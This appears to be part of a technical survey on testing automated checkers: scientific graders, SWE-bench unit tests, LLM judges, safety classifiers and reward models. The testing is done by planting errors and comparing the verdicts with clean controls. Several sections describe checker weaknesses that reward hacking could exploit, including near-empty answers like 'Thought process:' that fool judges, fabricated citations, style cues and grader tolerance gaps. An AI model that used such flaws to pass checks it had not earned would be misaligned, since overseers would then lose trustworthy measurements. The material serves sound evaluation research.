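The jsonschema validator parsed none of the wrong tool calls it received. Clean controls, meaning correct tool calls in the same format, would have exposed the problem. The validator would presumably have rejected those too, giving a false-alarm rate of 100% and a net detection of zero.

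Validators of numerical data can also accept wrong outputs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes a test of graders for 40 scientific tasks. The researchers damaged the reference solutions' output files in 780 ways, for instance by scaling the values, adding noise or shuffling rows. Thirty-five graders accepted nothing that was clearly wrong beyond their stated precision. Four accepted outputs that were scaled or corrupted beyond it. The last grader checked only the row count and minimum value of each table, so it gave full reward even when the locations of the optimum had been replaced by NaN ("not a number").

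Language models that tried to cheat the graders had not found any of these five weaknesses. Models look for shortcuts, while systematically damaging a correct file exposes wide tolerances and fields that the grader never reads. Four of the graders had a straightforward fix. The fifth accepted a map whose values were all 1.34 times too large, and fixing it requires an expert to decide how much error to allow in the method.

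A larger test found no such gaps. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), the verifiers rejected all 28,808 invalid outputs and still accepted harmless changes, such as reordering the facets of a three-dimensional shape. They accepted numerical errors up to 0.99 times the allowed tolerance and rejected errors of 1.01 times or more. This confirms that the code applies the tolerance as written, but it takes scientific judgement to decide whether the tolerance is sensible, as it did for the map.

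### How wrong programs pass unit tests

The most closely studied cases of wrong programs passing unit tests come from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an agent receives a bug report and a code repository and writes a change, called a patch. The benchmark then runs hidden tests to check whether the patch works. Developers wrote most of these tests to confirm their own original fix, not to tell good fixes from bad ones in general.

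*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that requires making a curve-fitting function handle missing data. Suppose *x* is 1, 2, missing, 4 and *y* is 3, 5, 7, 9. A correct fix drops the third pair and fits the curve to the other three. One agent's patch removed missing values from each list separately, which left three *x* values and four *y* values and caused an error. The patch still passed the benchmark because the original test had missing data in both lists.

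Another task asks for a database password to be passed to a program through an environment variable, which must contain text. The original test used the password "secret". *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added a test that used a number as the password, and 25 patches that had passed the original test failed it.

Tests can also check the wrong moment. If a video game character walks through a wall but still ends up in the right place, a test that inspects only its final position will miss the violation. In *GameLogicBench*, Che, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Their benchmark has 72 tasks in which agents program the rules of a game, and its checker examines the game at every update of the simulation. To test the checker, they wrote faulty programs that each lack one required capability, as well as alternative correct programs that it must accept.

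The researchers weakened the checker in two ways on 36 of the tasks and reran it on 666 faulty programs and on 488 agent solutions that the full checker had rejected.

| Checker | Faulty programs accepted | Tasks affected | Rejected solutions now accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state only, all scenarios | 236 (35.4%) | 34 of 36 | 64 (13.1%) |
| Every tick, public example scenario only | 508 (76.3%) | 36 of 36 | 418 (85.7%) |

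Checking only the final state let faulty programs through on nearly every task, but checking only the public example, which agents could see, was far worse. One task requires a character to climb low steps from any direction. Its public example has a single step approached from one side, so a program that works only from that side passes.

Che and colleagues also used the faulty programs to improve the checker. It originally accepted 127 of the 666, which led them to add 24 missing checks across 19 tasks. When they rescored solutions from nine models with the new checks, only three results changed, on two tasks, so the agents had seldom made the errors that these checks catch. The correct reference programs passed both before and after the repair, so testing the checker on correct programs alone would have revealed none of the 24 missing checks.

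Agents that write their own tests also miss faulty programs. In the study by Egashira and colleagues, 94% of the tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol were valid, meaning that the correct program passed them, but its test suites caught only 38% of the faulty programs. One specification required a command to accept several file paths. The faulty version ignored the second path, but the model's test supplied only one, so it missed the fault.

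### Strengthening a benchmark's tests

UTBoost and SWE-ABS both use language models to write extra tests for SWE-bench, but their estimates of how many accepted patches are wrong are very different.

UTBoost runs each new test on the developers' original fix and on an agent's patch. If the results differ, two researchers examine the case. They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests in two overlapping parts of the benchmark, Lite and Verified, and 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had marked as passing. In Verified, where humans had screened all 500 tasks, the new tests exposed 92 wrong patches.

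The parser that reads the test log also caused errors. It sometimes mistook a log message for a test name, so the benchmark lost the real test's result. Fixing the parser exposed 79 wrong patches in Verified, almost as many as the new tests did. Anyone testing a unit-test checker should therefore inject errors into complete runs, including the log and its parser, as well as into the programs.

SWE-ABS adds tests in two stages. First, a language model writes tests for the task, relaxes any that depend on details of the original fix, and adds more for relevant lines of code that no test has reached. Then a model alters the original fix to produce patches that pass the old tests, and three models vote on whether each patch is still correct. Wrong patches serve as corrupted outputs, and if one passes the new tests, the system writes another test to catch it. Correct patches serve as clean controls,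 and if one fails, the system loosens the test responsible.

The 30 top-ranked agents submitted 11,041 patches that the original SWE-bench Verified tests accepted. The UTBoost tests rejected 105 of these patches, and the SWE-ABS tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%), including at least one on 251 of the 500 tasks. Under the SWE-ABS tests, the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

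Most of the effect came from asking a model for more tests. These initial tests lowered scores by an average of 10.3 percentage points. The tests for unreached lines brought the average drop to 11.3 points, and the altered patches brought it to 14.6. Only the last stage uses fault injection, and it accounted for a little under a quarter of the total drop.

### The cost of strictness

It is natural to conclude that a fifth of the accepted patches were wrong, but the rejections alone don't establish that. As Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, point out, adding tests that a fixed set of patches must pass can only shrink the set that is accepted. Neither the detection rate *D* nor the false-alarm rate *F* can fall, and net detection changes by

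$$\Delta(D - F) = \Delta D - \Delta F, \qquad \Delta D \ge 0,\ \Delta F \ge 0$$

A count of newly rejected patches doesn't separate the wrong patches that the tests now catch from the correct ones that they now reject by mistake. The same problem arises in counting rejections after an answer checker starts to require a marker in maths answers, or a schema validator starts to forbid a field in tool calls.

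Yu, Cao and colleagues checked all 500 tasks for overly strict tests and found 53 whose new tests required behaviour specific to the original fix. They corrected those tests before counting the 2,184 rejections, and excluding the 53 tasks still leaves 1,683. They call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues note that this is the share of tasks with a faulty test, not the share of correct patches rejected. Users of the benchmark need the second figure, which Yu, Cao and colleagues don't report.

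*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 programs that a weak set of tests had accepted and additional tests had rejected. The researchers classified each program as wrong or as rejected for some other reason, such as invalid test input, a limit on computing resources, or a faulty added test. As they refined their rules, the share they counted as wrong fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48%. Treating every disagreement as a wrong program would have given about twice the final count of wrong acceptances.

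People can't always tell whether a patch is correct. Wu and colleagues describe an audit called PatchDiff, in which people examined 77 patches that behaved differently from the original fix. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, but were uncertain about the other 51 because bug reports often don't specify what should happen on the input where the patch and the original fix differ.

SWE-bench's original tests are also too strict in places. One task is to make a diagram tool show Python's type hints. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. The example comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not reliably solve. At least 59.4% had serious flaws, including 35.5% whose tests enforced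 details of the implementation. Because the audit covered only tasks the model struggled with, the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower.

Making a benchmark harder for agents doesn't make its tests better at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to the harder SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the advice after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Overly strict tests were one of the main problems, and human reviewers also found tests that checked too little in 9.4% of the tasks.

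Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tried to measure how strict the tests are. Two language models read each task's description and tests, and both flagged the tests as too strict on 23% of Verified tasks. One of the models then loosened the flagged requirements. When the researchers reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the reported bug, 61% passed.

Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so the researchers also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Of the patches that had failed those tests, 29% then passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected had missed a related case that the original test covered. The 61% therefore also includes some wrong patches. For instance, one loosened test would accept any absolute path that names the program pylint, even a nonsensical one.

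If all the rescued patches were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks. Applying the SWE-ABS tests to patches that had passed removed about 73 tasks on average. Both corrections are uncertain, but both can be partly right, because one set of tests can be too lenient on some tasks and too strict on others.

Maths checkers are more often too strict than too lenient. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based maths checkers accept are right, but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of right answers on average. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of right answers. Making a maths checker stricter would gain little, and a developer would do better to make it accept more ways of writing a correct answer.

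To measure both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, the tester needs clean controls that differ from the reference solution, such as fixes by several programmers or Che and colleagues' alternative programs. Model-written tests rarely avoided both errors on SWEPatchTest, a benchmark described by Wu and colleagues that tries such tests on many patches for each of 619 tasks. The best system wrote tests that failed on the original bug and passed on the official fix for 59% of tasks, but its tests also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every wrong one for only 9%. The 9% figure is subject to the same errors, because the benchmark used its own tests to label patches as correct or wrong.

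## Testing language-model judges and output classifiers

Unlike math-verify, a language-model judge has no rules that a programmer can read. To find out why it missed an error, a tester has to vary its input and compare the verdicts. The form of the request comes first, because it determines what counts as detecting an error.

### Four ways to ask for a verdict

The right answer to the bus problem is $600, but the corrupted solution reaches $800 because step 2 gives 108 − 12 as 98. A developer can ask a judge about this solution in four ways.

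| Form | The judge receives | It detects the error if it | The tester also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | One solution | Scores the $800 solution below its control | A cut-off, if the system turns scores into verdicts |
| Pairwise choice | Both solutions | Prefers the $600 solution | Both orders, and pairs in which both solutions are right |
| Reference-based | One solution and a model answer | Gives the $800 solution less than full marks | Right solutions worded differently from the model answer |
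| Rubric | One solution and a list of criteria | Marks a relevant criterion as unmet | A record of which criterion, if any, covers the error |

A pairwise judge that chooses at random is right half the time, and so is one that always prefers the first solution if the tester shuffles the order. Showing each pair in both orders exposes the judge that always prefers the first. A pairwise test can measure a false-alarm rate only if it includes pairs of equally good solutions, where the judge should declare a tie. In a reference-based test, the control must differ from the reference answer, because otherwise the judge could accept it by matching the text.

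The amount of text a judge receives also affects which errors it detects. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were better at finding omitted evidence when given a small part of a research agent's work, but better at noticing when a response strayed from its topic when given all of it.

### An early test with 22 kinds of error

In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested judges on long-form writing, factual questions, instructions with constraints, and reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo answered the prompts and then rewrote its answers with errors from 22 categories, such as a misspelling, a swapped name, an ignored format or a wrong unit. The researchers read a quarter of the rewrites in each category to improve their instructions to the model. Students then compared every rewrite with its original and labelled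 it valid, invalid or harmless.

This produced 1,884 answers with errors and 516 harmless edits as controls. Some controls were failed corruptions that the students had labelled harmless. The rest were paraphrases by Gemini 1.5 Pro, which people only partly checked.

The researchers tried eleven judging prompts on GPT-4 Turbo, and the table gives results for four of them. Each result is the percentage of edits that changed the judge's score or verdict, except for the reference-based prompt, where it is the percentage of edited answers that received less than full marks.

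| Form | Writing errors | Factual errors | Instruction errors | Reasoning errors | Harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score with explanation | 43 | 46 | 43 | 75 | 29 |
| Single score with grading rubric | 15 | 27 | 20 | 67 | 4 |
| Pairwise with detailed rules | 36 | 58 | 39 | 68 | 28 |
| Reference-based | 74 | 89 | 51 | 96 | 37 |

Doddapaneni and colleagues concluded that simple scoring prompts worked better than prompts with a rubric, but their own controls suggest otherwise. The simple prompt detected 52% of the 1,884 errors and the rubric prompt 33%. Subtracting how often each prompt's scores changed after harmless edits leaves 23 percentage points for the simple prompt and 29 for the rubric. The subtraction is rough, because the harmless edits did not match particular errors and some of the changed scores may have gone up, but it does show that the simple prompt's advantage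 came largely from unstable scores.

Llama-3-70B had the same problem more severely. When given a reference answer, it marked down about 97% of the wrong answers, the highest rate in the study, but also 87% of the harmless edits. Its net detection was therefore about 10 points, compared with 42 for GPT-4 Turbo.

Sometimes a judge described the error in its explanation but did not change the score. The coarse scale (1 to 3 for the rubric prompts) may have contributed, since extending it to 5 helped slightly.

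### Judges in 2026

Those judges are now obsolete. One of their best-known faults was that they changed their verdict when two answers swapped places. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran the same set of bias tests on two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The 2026 judges hardly ever changed their verdict after a swap. The researchers also tested eight typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text, and all eight changed verdicts after a swap.

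Current judges still miss many planted errors. *MAWILE* (2026), a tool for auditing judges, separately measures how often a verdict changes when the judge receives the same text again, how often it changes after a harmless edit, and how often it changes in the right direction after a damaging one. On one dataset, GPT-5.6 Luna detected 62.9% of the damaging edits. On another, its verdicts on the unedited items were 96.8% accurate, but it detected 41.1% of the damaging edits, so accuracy on ordinary items is a poor guide to how well a judge detects errors.

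The two measures can also rank judges differently. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026), judges from Anthropic and Google were statistically indistinguishable at telling good contest programs from bad ones. When the researchers planted defects in good programs, the Anthropic judge scored 0.84 for detection and the Google judge 0.75. The study measured each judge's detection only on programs it had rated acceptable before the edit. The detection scores therefore don't reflect false alarms, such as the failing scores the OpenAI judge gave 75 of the 134 good programs.

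### Errors that no criterion covers

A rubric can miss an error even if the judge applies every criterion correctly. Farrow, Li and colleagues measured this on three medical benchmarks in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026). A language model inserted one of 13 types of error, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, into a response. Software confirmed that nothing else had changed, and another model confirmed that the error was present and could affect care. Twelve clinicians reviewed a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered responses, and in 80% of their reviews they said that the error would change the diagnosis or the treatment.

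The judge then scored both versions against the benchmark's own rubric. The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie. Farrow and colleagues summarise the scores with a paired AUROC, which counts a tie as half a win:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{win}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{tie}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{win}) - P(\text{loss})\big]$$

The original wins if it scores higher than the corrupted version and loses if it scores lower. For a checker that only accepts or rejects, the win rate minus the loss rate is net detection. HealthBench, the best of the three benchmarks, reached 0.599, so the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost.

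Dosage errors were among the hardest to detect, although the clinicians strongly agreed that they mattered. This is because a rubric's author can foresee that a response might recommend the wrong treatment, but can't list every wrong number. When Farrow and colleagues took another set of rubrics and removed the criteria that check specific facts, ties on the hardest errors rose from 3.6% to 39%.

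They tried two remedies. The first, adding a criterion for each error type, caught 91% of fabricated evidence and 62% of treatment errors, but the judge also labeled real studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended. The second, checking each claim against search results, caught about 78% of the planted errors in 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original responses, and nobody checked whether those flags were right.

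### Answers the judge never works out

A judge may also miss an error because it does not work out the right answer itself. Testers can check for this by supplying the answer and seeing whether detection improves. In the 2024 study, giving GPT-4 Turbo a reference answer raised its detection of reasoning errors from 75% to 96%, and of factual errors from 46% to 89%. Reactions to harmless edits rose by only 8 points, so greater strictness explains little of the improvement.

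A judge cannot find some errors by reasoning alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant had retrieved a passage that gave a price per square foot, but replied that its passages did not contain the answer. A judge that received only the reply found nothing wrong in three runs, but flagged the reply when it also received the passages.

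Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison with three judges on a public benchmark of factual claims, changing only whether the judge received the source. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of good outputs accepted. Net detection, which is twice that average minus 1, rose from 13–17 points without the source to 55–59 with it. The worst judge with the source beat the best one without it, although the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. In another of their experiments, giving the judge only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the recall.

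A reference answer is not always a good substitute. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference answer helped on questions with a single right answer, but on news summaries, adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of the precision the article had provided. An article can be summarised well in many ways, so a difference from the reference is weak evidence of an error. *RAVEL* (2026) found that a good reference text was the most important part of a judge's set-up for writing tasks, but it measured agreement with people's ratings of overall quality, not error detection.

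### References the judge disregards

Some judges ignore a reference answer that contradicts what they learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, isolated this by replacing the original reference, for example changing the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann, and telling the judge to grade by the reference it received. Each question had two references and a candidate answer matching each, so the judge should accept two of the four combinations and reject the other two.

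On science questions with randomly chosen substitute answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The drop was worst where both the reference and the answer had changed, because judges often rejected answers that matched the reference they were given. The drop almost disappeared when the researchers substituted the answer the judge itself believed, which rules out a general inability to follow the instructions.

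The paper's results are more encouraging than its description of the problem as a fundamental limitation of such judges. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points. A version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering lost 13.8 points on the science questions, while the version without reasoning lost 49.3. The problem still matters to anyone whose answer key contains recent facts, since an older judge may reject correct answers.

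### Answers with almost no content

Reference-based judges can fail on much simpler inputs. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, the correct answer and one of ten responses that contained no solution. These responses included a blank space, a colon, the word "Solution" and the phrase "Thought process:".

| Judge | Average acceptance | Highest acceptance |
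|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The averages cover five sets of questions. Claude's highest rate came from a blank space on a set of school competition problems. These failures did not show up in ordinary accuracy on normal responses, where Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts agreed almost perfectly with people's, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88.

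Removing the question from the prompt, which left the judge only the response and the reference to compare, cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on grade-school maths from 87.6% to zero. A judge that has the question may solve it, find that its own answer matches the reference, and credit the response with the match. Consistent with this, asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts raised the rate to 95.5%. But the same change cut acceptances on general-knowledge questions from 51.4% to 5.3%, so this can't be the full explanation. Removing the question also won't always work, because many questions can't be judged from the answer alone.

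Training was a more reliable fix. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of each of 20,000 model solutions, labelled these sentences as wrong answers and added them to a judge's training data. The resulting judges accepted almost none of the ten responses, which had not appeared in training, and agreed with people as closely as before.

These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The test is very easy to repeat. Near-empty responses and garbled answers should each form their own error family. If the system already requires a marked final answer, it can detect near-empty responses without a judge.

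### Citations, confidence and tone

A tester can check whether a judge trusts citations by adding an invented one to a wrong answer. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, using pairwise tests of 500 questions each, and ran similar tests of confident wording and professional formatting. In every case, the wrong answer was presented impressively, while the right answer was plain or sounded hesitant.

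Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99.0% of the time against confident wording and 97.6% against formatting, but only 78.8% against fabricated citations. The confidence and citation tests used questions from the same benchmark, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the gap. Gemma 4 26B chose correctly 51.0% of the time against fabricated citations, which is close to chance.

A warning in the prompt about the bias raised Claude's figure to 90.6%. Asking Claude to review its first verdict for bias raised the figure only to 84.4%. In these reviews, Claude typically recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still called its verdict unbiased.

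Yin and colleagues added citations only to the wrong answers, so their test can't separate trust in citations from poor knowledge of the subject. As with format, the tester has to vary the citation and the content separately. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) did this in a test of language models generally, pairing both true and false claims with real and fabricated citations. Fabricated citations raised the models' error rate most when the claim was true, by 3 to 22 points. A judge that reacts this way would reject right answers, but if a test put citations only on wrong answers, the judge would score well just for distrusting the citations.

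Lukassen and colleagues also put the citation on the better answer in some prompts and on the worse one in others. As a baseline, the researchers sent the original prompt twice and subtracted:

$$\text{excess} = P(\text{verdict changes with the cue}) - P(\text{verdict changes on repetition})$$

If adding a citation changes 12% of verdicts and simply repeating the test changes 4%, only 8 percentage points are due to the citation. Typed decision models were most sensitive to emotional tone. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

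The cleanest test of claimed authority changes only the source label and keeps the text the same. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges preferred the same response most often when the label named an expert as its source, followed by an ordinary person, a language model, and an unknown source.

### Errors the judge shares with the upstream model

If a judge works out the answer itself and makes the same mistake as the upstream model, it will mark the wrong answer correct. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options.

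Suppose the judge also fails on 30% of the questions the upstream model gets wrong, and chooses the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. It then accepts 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of the wrong answers, compared with 10% if the two models chose their wrong options at random. Choosing a judge from another company helps only a little, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors even across companies.

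*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine judges that graded free-text answers without a reference. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, the more accurate of the two.

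Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, seem to contradict this. They altered a fact in a set of source passages, for instance changing a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%, and had GPT, Grok and Gemini models answer questions from the altered text. The same three models then judged every answer against the original passages. Each model caught planted errors in its own answers about as often as the other two did, with a difference of −0.5 points (95% interval −2.7 to +1.7). When an answer repeated the false fact, the judges caught it 84.6% of the time.

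The two results are compatible because Selvam and Ghosh's judges had the source, while Goel and colleagues' judges relied on their own knowledge. The planted errors also came from the altered passages, not from the models' own misconceptions, so there was no reason to expect the judge to share them. Testers can therefore use planted errors to check whether a judge is lenient towards its own model's writing, but they will usually miss shared misconceptions. To test for those, they need real wrong outputs from the upstream model, which they can compare with the judge's own answers to the same questions.

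Adding a different kind of judge may not help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident mistakes of a typed decision model.

### Pairs on either side of a policy line

An output classifier makes an error when it puts an output in the wrong category, whether or not the output is true. Suppose a company's policy forbids giving out private home addresses. The policy allows "The mayor's office is at 12 Market Street" but forbids "The mayor's home is at 12 Market Street", even if both are true. In a test, the second sentence serves as the corrupted output and the first as its clean control.

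If the violations and controls in a test all contain street addresses, a classifier that blocks every reply with an address catches all the violations but also blocks all the controls, so its net detection is zero. It would get a perfect score if the controls were recipes and weather reports instead. The two replies in a pair should therefore differ only in the feature that makes one a violation. They should also follow the same user request, because the request may be part of the classifier's input.

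*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier built using a harmful and a harmless example for every subcategory of its policy. The developers based the harmless examples on legitimate purposes such as journalism or medical care. A test of such a classifier needs new pairs, but covering every subcategory is a good rule for the test too, because an average over the whole policy can hide a category in which the classifier blocks everything.

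People have to label the pairs, since no calculation can determine whether a reply breaks the policy, and policies differ. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found that public benchmarks disagree about borderline text, so Qwen3Guard has a third label, "Controversial". Counting such text as unsafe fits the Aegis benchmark, while counting it as safe fits OpenAIMod. A tester can have several people label each reply under one written policy and report the pairs they disagree about separately, so that a stricter reading of the policy isn't mistaken for a classifier error.

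The rate at which harmless text is blocked should be reported separately. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which tests when models refuse requests, uses held-out pairs and reports one refusal rate for requests that deserve refusal and another for their acceptable counterparts. The study used the classifier WildGuard to recognise refusals, but its evaluation code counted any classifier output without the expected phrase as "not a refusal", including outputs it could not read. The researchers could not recover these unreadable outputs afterwards.

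Many published evaluations use XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The safe prompts contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. LR-GUARD, the classifier in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), wrongly flagged 10 of the 250 safe prompts (4.00%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 7%). Because XSTest consists of prompts, it can't replace pairs of responses in a test of an output classifier.

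On a second benchmark, WildJailbreak, LR-GUARD detected 96.7% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.05% of harmless ones. Of the prompts it flagged, 99% were harmful, but so were about nine tenths of all the test prompts. If only 1% of prompts were harmful and the two detection rates stayed the same, only about 10% of flagged prompts would be harmful. Ordinary harmless prompts are probably easier to recognise than the benchmark's, so a developer should measure false alarms on the harmless text that users actually send and receive.

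## Testing reward models

A reward model returns a number, so a tester can't count rejections as with a judge or a unit test. What the number means depends on how developers train the model. Usually they collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which answer is better, and adjust the model until its scores reproduce those choices. If answers *a* and *b* score *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*), the standard formula (the Bradley–Terry model) gives the probability that people prefer *a*:

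$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

### Why there is no universal pass mark

The formula contains only the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt would change neither the probabilities nor the model's fit to the training data. Scores for different prompts therefore have no common zero point. A right answer to a hard physics question might score −1 and a wrong answer to an easy one might score 3, so a pass mark of 0 would reject the right answer and accept the wrong one.

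Using a pass mark anyway can mean rejecting many correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A lower pass mark would have accepted more of both. Some developers instead train reward models on answers labelled right or wrong, so that the score estimates the probability that an answer is correct. A pass mark makes more sense for these models, provided the estimates are accurate.

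For the usual kind of reward model, the tester has to compare each clean output with its corrupted twin, under the same prompt.

### The margin and the effect of rewording

Suppose a reward model scores a clean answer 2.1 and its corrupted version 1.8. The *margin* is the clean score minus the corrupted score, here 0.3. A positive margin means the model ranked the pair correctly, but the formula converts 0.3 into a preference of only 57% for the clean answer. The model's *pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs with a positive margin, which is 50% for random scoring.

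To find out whether a 0.3 difference is large, the tester writes five harmless rewordings of the clean answer, which score 1.6, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4. Rewording changes the score by up to 0.8, much more than the error does, and one of the five correct versions scores below the corrupted answer. The model ranked the original pair correctly partly because of how the answers happened to be worded.

Dividing the margin by the standard deviation of the reworded scores (0.30) gives a ratio of 1.0. This ratio is useful for comparing reward models that use different scales. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 10 would not change their order or the ratio, but it would raise the margin to 3 and the implied preference to 95%.

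Accuracy and margin can also change separately. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on human preferences after swapping "better" and "worse" in a random share of the pairs. For a small model based on DeBERTa, swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average margin, yet accuracy was still above 61% with 30% swapped. Checking only accuracy could have missed much of the damage. With half the labels swapped, the data contained no information about quality, but the scores still tended to rise with the length of the answer (a correlation of 0.39, up from 0.16 with clean labels).

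### Style against substance

Length complicates testing because better answers are often longer. *RRM* (2024) points out that if 80% of the preferred answers in a test are longer than the rejected ones, a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens.

In many earlier tests, a strong model wrote the good answer and a weak model wrote the bad one, so a reward model could succeed by recognising the stronger model's style. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *RM-Bench* by having GPT-4o write both answers. For chat questions, they prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors, and people checked the results. For maths and code, they sampled answers repeatedly until they had one right and one wrong.

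In one example, a reward model scored answers about Schrödinger's cat. A correct answer, which named quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version with the same mistake scored 4.66.

Each answer came in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The researchers compared every right version with every wrong one and grouped the nine comparisons by which answer had the more elaborate style. The table shows accuracy for four of the models they tested.

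| Model | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest average, 70.1%, but did worse than chance when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Liu and colleagues call this last column "hard accuracy" and treat it as a measure of resistance to style, but a bias towards plain answers can also raise it. SOLAR did best in the last column and worst in the first, which suggests that its hard accuracy is high partly because of such a bias. The middle column is the safest measure of how well a model detects errors, and the difference between the outer two shows the direction and size of its style bias.

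*reWordBench* found that formatting gave away the right answer in the maths questions of RewardBench, a popular older benchmark. The right answer always appeared in LaTeX's box command, and the wrong one always followed an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy in one case from more than 95% to 73%. *reWordBench* tried 28 kinds of rewrite in all. Of the seven conventional reward models it tested, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28. Scores often changed a lot even when the order of the two answers stayed the same, so accuracy alone understated the instability.

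The researchers also tried to train the problem away, by penalising a model for scoring a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ differently from the original answer *y* to a prompt *x*:

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

Here *s* is the rating the model should reproduce and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. On chat prompts, rewriting lowered an ordinarily trained model's accuracy by 15.3 points, and the penalty reduced this drop to 7.9. Accuracy rose from 78.3% to 82.6% on the rewritten chat prompts but fell by about three points on the original ones. On safety prompts, the drop from rewriting also shrank, but only because accuracy on the original prompts was lower. Accuracy on the rewritten safety prompts fell slightly, from 75.3% to 73.1%. Such a penalty could also make a model less sensitive to small errors, which a tester would notice only with corrupted twins.

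### Newer reward models

The models in the table above are now old. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested the 2024 Skywork model and its successor of the same size. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five areas, the model must score the one right answer highest out of four, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

The wrong answers to factual questions included both ordinary mistakes and subtle errors that the researchers had told a model to make. They kept an answer only if two language models agreed on whether it was accurate. For precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u", a program checked whether the answer complied. To get answers that missed the point, they altered the prompt slightly and had a model answer the altered version.

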